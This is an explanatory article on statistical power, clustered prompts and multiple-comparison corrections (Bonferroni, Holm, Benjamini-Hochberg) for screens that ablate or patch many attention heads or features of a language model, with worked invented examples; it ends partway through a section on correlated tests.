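# Statistical power and multiple-comparison correction when screening many components of a language model

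## What does a screen of model components measure?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of the network produce a given behaviour, and how. Such studies often begin with a screen. Researchers pick one kind of part, alter every part of that kind one at a time, record how much the model's output changes on a set of prompts, and keep the parts with the largest average changes for closer study.

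A screen can cover hundreds or hundreds of thousands of parts, often with few prompts. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve small logic problems, used 60 samples in each of most of its experiments. When each part's average comes from so few prompts, chance alone will move some parts up the list and others down. Interpreting a part's place on the list is therefore partly a statistical problem, and the first step is to establish what the numbers measure.

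### Attention heads and other components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, forms a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the token's vector. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so a researcher can switch one off and leave the others running, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Some heads have a job that can be described in one sentence. For example, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday"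 and "January" into "February" in models of 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though these heads also do other work.

A component is any part of a model whose effect a researcher can measure separately, such as a head, a neuron or an edge. Neurons are the small units that process each token's vector on its own between rounds of attention, and edges are the connections that carry one part's output to a later part. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, scored the edges of reasoning models and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then switched off about five to ten of the heads they had identified this way to see whether scores on mathematics problems fell.

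The largest screens use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or more. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in total. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the heads behind one grammatical task in this model. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Groups of these heads share key and value weights, but each head has its own output that can be altered. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released dictionaries of features for Google's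 Gemma 2 models. The smallest dictionaries hold about 16,400 features and the largest about a million, with more than 30 million across the whole collection. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists widths of 16,000 and 262,000 for the successor collection.

### From one component to one number

An item is one stimulus, usually a prompt or a pair of prompts. To measure anything on an item, a researcher needs a single number that summarises the model's output. In the example that Wang and colleagues made standard, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". A token's logit is the model's raw score for it, before the scores are converted to probabilities. One such summary number is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, here Mary minus John. Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56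 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. That difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference.

In an invented example, the intact model gives Mary a logit of 15.2 and John 11.6, a difference of 3.6. With one head disabled, the logits are 14.4 and 11.9, a difference of 2.5. The per-item effect of that head is the intact difference minus the altered one, 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1. A positive effect means that the head was supporting the right answer. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so the same finding can have opposite signs in different papers. Under either convention, real heads have effects of both signs. Wang and colleagues, for example, found heads whose removal raised the logit difference.

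Researchers can disable a component in several ways. Ablation replaces its output with an uninformative value. Zero is the obvious choice, but it is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference sentences used three unrelated names instead of repeating one, so the average kept the grammar of the sentence but lost the information about which name was repeated.

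Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the other prompt with a single component overwritten by its saved value, and records how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, any effect comes from whatever in the component depends on the landmark. Patching a component that only registers that the text is in English has no effect.

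The direction of the patch also affects the result. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting only one changes little because the other still does the job. If the job needs both heads, restoring only one in a corrupted run changes little. In both cases, a component that takes part in the behaviour has a small measured effect, and adding more prompts will not make that effect larger.

Exact ablation and patching need a fresh run of the model for every component on every item. For 1,600 heads and 60 prompts that is 96,000 runs. Attribution patching is the usual shortcut. It computes the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference would change if the component's output moved slightly, and multiplies it by the difference between the two outputs:

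effect ≈ (original output − replacement output) × gradient of the logit difference

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component at once, but the formula treats the model as linear, which it is not. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two ways in which the approximation misses components that exact patching would find, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a score for flagging heads whose estimates are suspect. Many researchers therefore use the approximation to select candidates and then measure those exactly. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) did this when screening all 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B as the model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. At each decision, the study ran exact ablation on 40 heads selected using the approximation and on the 16 that led the running ranking. Saha Roy rates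 the approximate stage as only moderately faithful to the exact effects.

The result also depends on which output number is used. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the model started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the same parts of GPT-2 XL and scored them by both probability and logit difference. The last token of the sentence's subject appeared noticeably more important when scored by probability. For features of a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary never rebuilds the model's vector perfectly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that swapping in the rebuilt vector therefore mixes the effect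 of the feature with the effect of the rebuilding error. Adding the error back in removes that part of the problem.

### The table behind a screen

Measuring every component on every item gives a table with items as rows and components as columns. The small table below contains invented effects, in units of logit difference. Its first cell is the worked example above.

| Item | Head A | Head B | Head C |
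|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Mean** | **1.00** | **0.15** | **1.20** |

A screen averages each column and ranks the averages. Head C comes first, then A, then B. A real table has the same layout but 144, 1,600 or 16,400 columns.

Saha Roy's data contain 2,064 decisions about the first letter of a code, but these come from only 100 of the model's written reasoning traces, and decisions within a trace may well resemble each other. Saha Roy averaged over traces. Treating the decisions as 2,064 separate rows would have made the results look more precise than they were.

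The average at the foot of a column is a sample mean. Researchers normally want the population mean effect, which is the average over every prompt of the relevant kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that searches for important components should be understood as estimates of a population quantity from a limited sample. Exact ablation on one prompt has essentially no measurement error, since running the same model on the same text gives the same logits, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small, the effects varied widely between prompts, even within a single task.

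The standard deviation is the typical distance of a per-item effect from the column's mean. The standard error is the typical distance of the sample mean from the population mean, and for independent items it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. Adding items shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because the standard deviation is a property of the component and the kind of prompt.

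To judge whether a sample mean could be an accident of the prompts, a statistician sets up a null hypothesis, in a screen usually that the component's population mean effect is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a sample mean at least as far from zero as the one obtained. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. A test declares an effect when the p-value falls below a cutoff, by custom 0.05. For the three heads a standard t-test, which assumes that effects follow a bell curve, gives:

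| Head | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.179 | 0.073 | below 0.001 | 0.81 to 1.19 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.709 | 0.698 | 0.15 | −0.59 to 2.99 |

The confidence interval in the last column is the range of population means that the data do not rule out at the 0.05 cutoff.

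A test gives a false positive when it declares an effect but the population mean is zero, and a false negative when it misses an effect that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a stated size. If the true mean effect of head C were 1.2, with the spread seen here, a test on six items would have a power of about 0.3, so about seven in ten such experiments would miss the effect. A cutoff that gives a tolerable false-positive rate for one component can produce many false positives across 1,600.

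### Three questions that one ranking cannot settle

The head with the largest average in this table is the only one whose effect the test could not distinguish from zero. This is possible because whether a component has any effect, whether that effect is large, and whether it outranks the others are separate questions. Screens often combine them in a single list, but each needs different evidence.

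The test against zero is used to detect whether a component has any effect on average. Heads A and B pass it, but this supports only a modest claim. Every head adds something to vectors that later layers use, so a population mean of exactly zero would be a coincidence, and with enough prompts even a trivial effect will give a tiny p-value. Failing the test is also weak evidence that a component has no effect. The test may have had low power, or the component may push the answer up on half the prompts and down on the other half, so that its mean is near zero even though it matters on every prompt.

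To show that an effect is large, a researcher needs an estimate with its interval and a reference value to compare it with. Head B's interval ends at 0.21, which is small compared with the intact logit difference of 3.6, even if its p-value is very low. Head A's interval runs from 0.81 to 1.19, between a fifth and a third of the intact difference. Head C's interval includes both zero and 2.99, so six items are too few to show whether its effect is small or large. The clinical coding study provides a comparison for groups of heads. Saha Roy reports that ablating the top eight heads removed 0.62 of the model's margin in favour of a code's first letter (the margin is a version of the logit difference with many wrong answers), while ablating eight random heads removed almost nothing.

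A ranking depends on differences between components, which testing each column against zero doesn't measure. The direct evidence is the difference between two heads on the same items. Head C exceeds head A by 0.2 on average, with a standard error of 0.65, so the data give no real reason to rank C first. If the researcher had used only items 2, 4 and 6, C would have come last. As Saha Roy puts it, "A ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top", and it would have one even if no head had any effect. A claim about which components lead needs gaps between them that are large compared with the standard errors of those gaps, or a second set of prompts on which the same components rank highest.

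## How many items does it take to measure one component's effect?

Six items were enough to estimate the mean effect of head A reliably, but not that of head C, because head C's effect varies more from item to item relative to its mean. The standardised effect size, d, measures this as the mean per-item effect divided by its standard deviation across items. In those six items, d is 5.6 for head A and 0.70 for head C. Once the researcher has chosen a p-value cutoff and a power, the number of items a test needs depends only on d.

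### The sample size for a single test

Suppose a head has a population mean effect μ and a standard deviation σ, and the researcher measures it on n independent items. The standard error of the sample mean is σ/√n. A two-sided test at the 0.05 cutoff declares an effect when the sample mean lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a bell curve has 2.5% of its area beyond that point on each side. For 80% power, the sample mean has to pass that line in 80% of experiments. Sample means scatter around μ, and 80% of them fall above μ minus 0.84 standard errors. The two conditions meet when μ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing the standard error as σ/√n and solving for n gives:

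n = ((z for α/2 + z for power) / d)² = (2.80 / d)² ≈ 7.85 / d²

Here α is the cutoff, and each z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the chosen error rate on the bell curve. Miller (2024) derives the same formula the same way in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper on the statistics of language-model tests.

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 32 items, and detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 196. Halving the effect size d quadruples the number of items. The formula can also be written n ≈ 7.85 × CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean, or 1/|d|. This version is convenient for components because their effects often differ widely between prompts.

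| d | CV | 7.85 / d² | Items needed with a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 7.85 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 12.3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31.4 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 196 | 199 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 785 | 787 |

The constant 7.85 applies to one test of one component chosen in advance. It rises with higher power (to 10.5 for 90%) and with the stricter cutoff needed to search many components.

The numbers in the last column are larger because the formula treats σ as known, while in practice the researcher estimates it from the same items as the mean. A small sample sometimes gives too low a standard deviation by chance, which makes an ordinary mean look many standard errors away from zero. The t distribution allows for this by raising the significance threshold. With six items the threshold is 2.57 standard errors instead of 1.96, and a researcher who kept 1.96 would get false positives about 11% of the time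 instead of 5%. The correction adds about two items at any d in the table, which is a large increase when the formula gives 8 and a trivial one when it gives 785. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit files of R code, found a mean paired difference of 0.119 in its pilot, with a standard deviation of 0.309, so d was 0.385. For that d, the simple formula gives 53 pairs and the t-based one gives 55.

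### What a fixed number of items can detect

Often the number of items is already settled, by a dataset or a computing budget. Turning the formula round then gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that the test would find with the stated power:

minimum detectable d = 2.80 / √n

For the 60 samples that *A Implies B* used in most of its experiments, the minimum detectable effect is 0.36 standard deviations. If a head's effects had a standard deviation of 0.9 logits, that would be about 0.33 logits. The test could still detect smaller effects, but with less than 80% power, and it would miss effects below about 0.23 logits more than half the time. With 240 items, the minimum detectable effect would fall to about 0.16 logits.

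To plan a study, a researcher needs a value of d before seeing the results. One reasonable way to get it is to divide the smallest effect worth detecting by the standard deviation from a pilot. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.6, effects below a tenth of that don't matter, and the pilot's standard deviation is 0.9. Then d is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, and a t-test needs 52 items.

The pilot can't be tiny, though. If per-item effects are normally distributed, six items narrow the true standard deviation only to between 0.62 and 2.45 times its estimate. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it is uncertain by a factor of about 15. Thirty pilot items reduce that factor to about 3.

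Post hoc power analysis, which calculates power by putting the observed mean into the formula after the experiment, is a mistake. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) advises against it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* also points out that the resulting figure adds nothing to the p-value, and reports minimum detectable effects instead.

### Comparing two heads on the same items

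The formula also covers the difference between two heads' effects, with the mean and standard deviation of the difference in place of those of one head. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a difference between heads D and E is:

variance of (D − E) = variance of D + variance of E − 2 × correlation × SD of D × SD of E

The correlation is between the two heads' effects across items. It tends to be positive if some items make every head's effect larger, for instance because the intact model is more confident on them. If the researcher measures the two heads on separate sets of items, the last term is zero.

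Suppose two heads have mean effects of 1.0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are measured on separate items, the variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and detecting the gap of 0.2 requires 7.85 × 0.50 / 0.2² = 98.1, or 99 items for each head. If they are measured on the same items and their effects have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.10 and only 20 items are needed. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), a review of designs in psychology, gives the general rule that measuring both conditions on the same participants divides the standardised effect by √(1 − correlation). Here that is √0.2, so the required sample shrinks fivefold.

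In a screen, every head already has a value on every item, so this gain requires no extra measurements. Researchers lose it when they judge two heads by whether their confidence intervals overlap. With 20 items, the intervals for the two invented heads are 0.77 to 1.23 and 0.57 to 1.03, which overlap heavily. The interval for the paired difference is 0.05 to 0.35, which excludes zero.

The gain depends on the correlation and is easy to miscalculate. Miller gives an example of two language models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5. The formula gives a variance of 1/12 for the difference, but Miller prints 1/9 and so calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, when 727 would be enough.

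Pairing increases the variance of the difference when the two heads' effects are negatively correlated, which happens if one head has large effects on the prompts where the other has small ones. At a correlation of −0.5, the two invented heads would need 148 items. Pairing helps little when one head's effect varies far more than the other's. Heads A and C in the six-item table have a correlation of about 0.64, but almost all the variance of their difference comes from head C. The difference has a standard deviation of 1.6, so confirming a gap of 0.2 would take about 500 items.

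### Prompts from the same template

Every calculation so far assumes independent items. Researchers often generate prompts from templates, which breaks that assumption. A template such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [thing] to" yields thousands of sentences with the same grammar and the important words in the same positions. If a head responds to one of those shared properties, its effect will be consistently high or consistently low across the template's prompts, so each additional prompt provides less new information than an independent item would.

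The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the overlap. It is the share of the variance in per-item effects that comes from differences between templates. At 0, two prompts from one template are no more alike than two prompts from different templates. At 1, all prompts from a template give the same effect, and one of them would be enough. With k prompts from each template, every prompt's effect correlates with those of k − 1 others, and the variance of the sample mean exceeds σ²/n by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

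design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. For 200 prompts from 10 templates with an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 200 prompts are worth about 30. The same 200 prompts are worth more when they come from more templates:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
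|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |

Generating more prompts from the 10 templates barely helps. However many the researcher adds, the equivalent number never exceeds 10/0.3, or about 33.

Ignoring the templates raises the false-positive rate as well as reducing power. In the first row, the usual standard error would be too small by a factor of √6.7, or 2.6. If the head's mean effect over all templates of this kind were zero, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would give a false positive about 45% of the time.

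Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each template as a cluster. For every pair of items in a cluster, the researcher multiplies the two items' deviations from the overall mean, then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. If prompts from one template tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Otherwise, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to its usual value.

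Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of 3.05. The factor was only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. It was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.28 for clusters of ten. These figures are for the accuracy of whole models, so the ICC of a head's effect has to be estimated from that head's own data, and it may differ between heads.

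With only a few templates, it is simpler to average the effects within each template and run a t-test on the averages. Ten templates give ten averages, so the t-test's significance threshold is 2.26 standard errors. Saha Roy's averaging over reasoning traces follows the same logic.

### Words and prompts as samples

Psychologists faced this problem with words long before it arose with prompts. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised a standard practice in research on language and memory. Researchers showed a list of words to a group of people and tested whether the result was likely to hold for other people. They wrote their conclusions as if it would also hold for other words, without testing that.

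Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, explain the difference with two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In the first, a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Testing more people on the same six words makes the first claim more certain but barely strengthens the second. A factor is fixed when the levels in the experiment are the only ones of interest, and random when they are a sample from a larger population. Clark complained that researchers analysed words as fixed and then discussed them as random. As Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) put it, the space of possible words and sentences is too large to model except as a source of random variation.

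Clark built on a 1964 paper by Edmund Coleman and proposed a statistic that combines an analysis across people with an analysis across words. Forster and Dickinson tested it with simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, either analysis alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, but Clark's combined test was very conservative when the words differed little from each other.

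Researchers outside language research were slow to treat stimuli as a sample. Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that analyses seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings. They recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates variation between people and variation between stimuli separately and counts both as uncertainty. Westfall and colleagues surveyed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 should have treated their stimuli as a sample. They knew of no primary study in that field that had treated both people and stimuli as samples.

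Westfall and colleagues' reanalysis of real data resembles a screen of model components. In one dataset, 111 people had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and 3 geometric shapes, and they tested 100 brain regions for a stronger response to faces. In the usual analysis, 59 regions passed the threshold. When they treated the stimuli as a sample, only 2 did. For the contrast between angry and fearful faces, the count fell from 27 to 0. The region with the strongest result in the usual analysis, an area known for its response to faces, no longer passed. Its response varied so much from face to face that 20 faces were too few to estimate its average reliably. Head C, which has a large mean and a larger spread, has the same problem.

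Using more stimuli largely removed the gap between the two analyses. In another dataset, each person solved arithmetic problems from a pool of over 7,000, and treating the problems as a sample lowered the test statistics by only 4%. For a set of six stories that nearly everyone heard, the reduction was 45%. Westfall and colleagues add that having too few stimuli can limit power no matter how many participants take part.

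When an ablation study uses one trained model, all the uncertainty in a head's mean effect comes from the prompts. If researchers train the same architecture several times and claim that the result holds for such models in general, the trained models are a second sample. Testing ten of these models on five prompts would then support a claim about other such models on those five prompts, but provide little evidence about the task in general.

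### Power by simulation

The formulas cover means of items or of equal-sized clusters. For anything more complicated, a researcher can estimate power by simulation. In Card and colleagues' version, the researcher writes down a process that generates artificial data with a chosen number of items, a hypothesised effect and a realistic variance, then uses it to generate many datasets and tests each one. The estimated power is the share of datasets that give a statistically significant result.

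Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, did this with clustered items. They wanted to know how much a model that checks reasoning about images would gain from choosing the best of four actions for each item, such as looking again or stopping, over using one action throughout. No simple formula gives the power for such a quantity. Their simulation used templates of eight items and gave each template a best action. An item inherited that action with a set probability, the dependence, and otherwise drew its own. For a true gain of 0.03 in the probability of a correct judgement, the power was:

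| Templates | Items | Power at dependence 0.5 | Power at dependence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 160 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 320 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 640 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 160 | 1,280 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Cakiroglu and colleagues chose 160 templates, the smallest number in their grid with at least 90% power under the stronger dependence. If they had assumed the weaker dependence, 80 would have seemed enough. In the data they eventually used, the correlation between items from the same source was about 0.25, so the choice was cautious.

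The same method works for a head's effect. A researcher with pilot data can draw templates at random, compute the mean effect, and repeat this for different numbers of templates. Each draw should take a template with all its prompts, as Miller recommends for clusters, because drawing prompts individually would lose the dependence between prompts from the same template.

### When to repeat an item and when to add new ones

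Measuring the same item again can also reduce uncertainty, but only the part that comes from noise in the measurement. With n items and K measurements of each, the variance of the mean is:

variance of the mean = (variance between items + variance within an item / K) / n

Exact ablation on a fixed prompt gives the same result every time, so repeating it wastes computation. Averaging over repeats helps when the procedure involves chance, as when the model samples its reasoning word by word or the researcher replaces a head's output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt.

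In psychology, responses often vary more within a person than between people. In *Power contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019) reanalysed a reaction-time experiment in which a misleading cue slowed 38 people by 51 milliseconds on average. The standard deviation was 41 milliseconds between people and 151 within a person. A study could reach 80% power with more than 20 people and fewer than 10 trials each, or with 8 people and more than 50 trials each. Further trials help little once the variance within a person, divided by the number of trials K, is small compared with the variance between people. In one of their simulations this happened at around 50 trials.

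Miller works out a case in which a language model answers each item right or wrong, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance between items is 1/12 and the variance within an item is 1/6. Two answers per item reduce the variance of the mean by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of items halves the variance, and quadrupling the number cuts it to a quarter. For a fixed number of runs, new items therefore always reduce the variance at least as much as repeats. Repeats make sense when new items are expensive. If preparing an item costs as much as c runs, the best number of answers per item is √(c × variance within / variance between), which in Miller's case is 4 when c is 8.

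Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, just to reduce noise. In a similar true-or-false example, if the model always gave its more probable answer, the variance within a question would vanish, but the variance between questions would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single sampled answer. Where the answer is a single token, reading its probability directly removes the noise within a question without increasing the variance between questions.

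Adding prompts from an existing template averages out differences between prompts, but averaging out differences between templates takes new templates. With an ICC of 0.3, detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes 68 templates of 20 prompts each, or 1,360 prompts, but only 199 prompts if each has its own template. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* had the same limitation with tasks instead of templates. Some of its comparisons covered 18 tasks, with 3 repeats in one condition and 13 in the other. For one model, a wording change appeared to raise correctness by 27.6 percentage points, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the study could neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size. More repeats would have reduced the noise within each task, but not the variation between tasks.

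## How do Bonferroni-type and false-discovery corrections change what a screen reports?

The sample sizes so far are for one test of one component chosen in advance. A screen runs the same test on every component, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect on a task, testing each one at the 0.05 cutoff would give 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives on average. For the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B, the average would be 80.

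If the tests are independent, the chance that all 144 come out negative is 0.95 to the power of 144, or 0.0006, so the chance of at least one false positive is 99.9%. Correlation between heads changes this chance but leaves the average number of false positives at 7.2. It makes them cluster, so that one set of prompts gives none and another gives dozens.

False positives remain a problem even when some heads have real effects. Suppose 100 of the 1,600 heads have a real effect and each test has 80% power. The screen would flag 80 of those heads and 5% of the other 1,500, or 75 more. Nearly half of the 155 flagged heads would be false positives.

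A correction replaces the 0.05 cutoff with a stricter one. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. Others limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. This share counts as zero when no results are declared positive.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff α by the number of tests, m. At α = 0.05, the corrected cutoff is 0.00035 for 144 heads and 0.00003 for 1,600. Multiplying each p-value by m to get an adjusted p-value, then comparing that with 0.05, gives the same result.

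Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that the Bonferroni correction works. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Each of these has a probability of at most α/m of producing a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most m₀ × α/m and therefore at most α. The proof makes no assumption about how the tests are related, so the guarantee holds however strongly the heads' effects are correlated.

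Adding up the probabilities gives the exact answer only if two false positives never happen together. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains why this seemingly very pessimistic assumption makes little difference to the cutoff when the tests are independent. With many tests and a tiny cutoff, two false positives at once are rare anyway. For 1,600 independent tests, the exact cutoff is 0.0000321 and the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0000313. A much looser cutoff is possible only when the tests are positively associated.

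Holm's procedure finds at least as many positives as Bonferroni, with the same bound on the chance of any false positive. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its cutoff, and every head before that point counts as a positive.

Holm also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence among the p-values. The first true null hypothesis it could wrongly reject is the one with the smallest p-value. When the procedure reaches that hypothesis, all m₀ true nulls are still in the remaining list, so the cutoff is at most α/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value that low is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

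Suppose a screen of ten heads gives these p-values:

0.001, 0.0052, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.034, 0.048, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80

Without correction, seven heads pass at 0.05. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.005, which only the first head meets. Holm's second cutoff is 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so the second head passes too. The third head's p-value of 0.008 exceeds its cutoff of 0.00625, so Holm stops with two positives. Holm rarely gains much over Bonferroni in a large screen. After 20 positives among 1,600 heads, its cutoff has risen by only about 1%.

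### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Avoiding even one false positive is a strict aim for a screen. Shalizi gives the example of his first brain-imaging dataset, which involved about 16,000 tests, one for each small block of the brain. Wrongly marking one or two blocks as active would have done little harm. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead to limit the expected share of false positives among reported findings, and they listed screening among the uses. They wrote that researchers running a screen want as many candidates as possible, but that too large a share of false leads would burden the confirmation stage.

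The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) starts from the same sorted list. For a target rate q, the researcher compares the p-value at rank i with

(i / m) × q

and finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below this value. That head and all those ranked before it count as positives.

In the example, the cutoffs rise in steps of 0.005. The fifth p-value, 0.019, is below its cutoff of 0.025. The sixth, 0.034, is above 0.030, and no later one passes, so BH declares five heads. It declares every head up to the last one that passes, so a head can miss its own cutoff and still be declared. If the second and third p-values were both 0.011, the second would be above its cutoff of 0.010, but BH would declare the same five heads.

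Benjamini and Hochberg also describe their procedure as choosing the single cutoff that passes the most results while keeping an estimate of the false share at or below q. If a researcher tests m heads at a cutoff c, the expected number of false positives is at most m × c. Dividing this by the number of heads that pass gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. At c = 0.019, five heads pass and at most 0.19 false positives are expected, so the estimate is 3.8%. At c = 0.034, six heads pass and the estimate is 0.34/6, or 5.7%, which is too high.

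BH's p-value cutoff therefore rises with the number of heads that pass. If 80 of 1,600 heads pass, the cutoff is 0.0025, which is 80 times Bonferroni's. If only one passes, the two cutoffs are the same.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied both corrections to 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Nine had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni left three, which concerned allergic reactions and bleeding. BH added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095, because the fourth cutoff is 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.013. The trial's investigators had claimed the reduction in deaths without any correction, and the data supported that claim under FDR control but not under family-wise control.

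A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over imagined repetitions of the whole screen. A particular list of five heads has a false share of 0%, 20%, 40% or more, and the researcher doesn't know which. If no head has a real effect, every declared head is a false positive, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. BH then returns an empty list at least 95% of the time if the tests are independent.

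### When the tests are correlated

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. A screen measures every head on the same items, so its tests are almost never independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001). Roughly, a higher test statistic for a head with no real effect must never make high statistics for the other heads less likely. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, this condition holds if the statistic for each head with no real effect has a correlation of zero or more with the statistic for every other head.

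A screen can easily break this condition. Heads have effects of both signs, so researchers usually run two-sided tests. The one-sided result does not automatically apply to two-sided tests. Some pairs of heads can also have negatively correlated effects.

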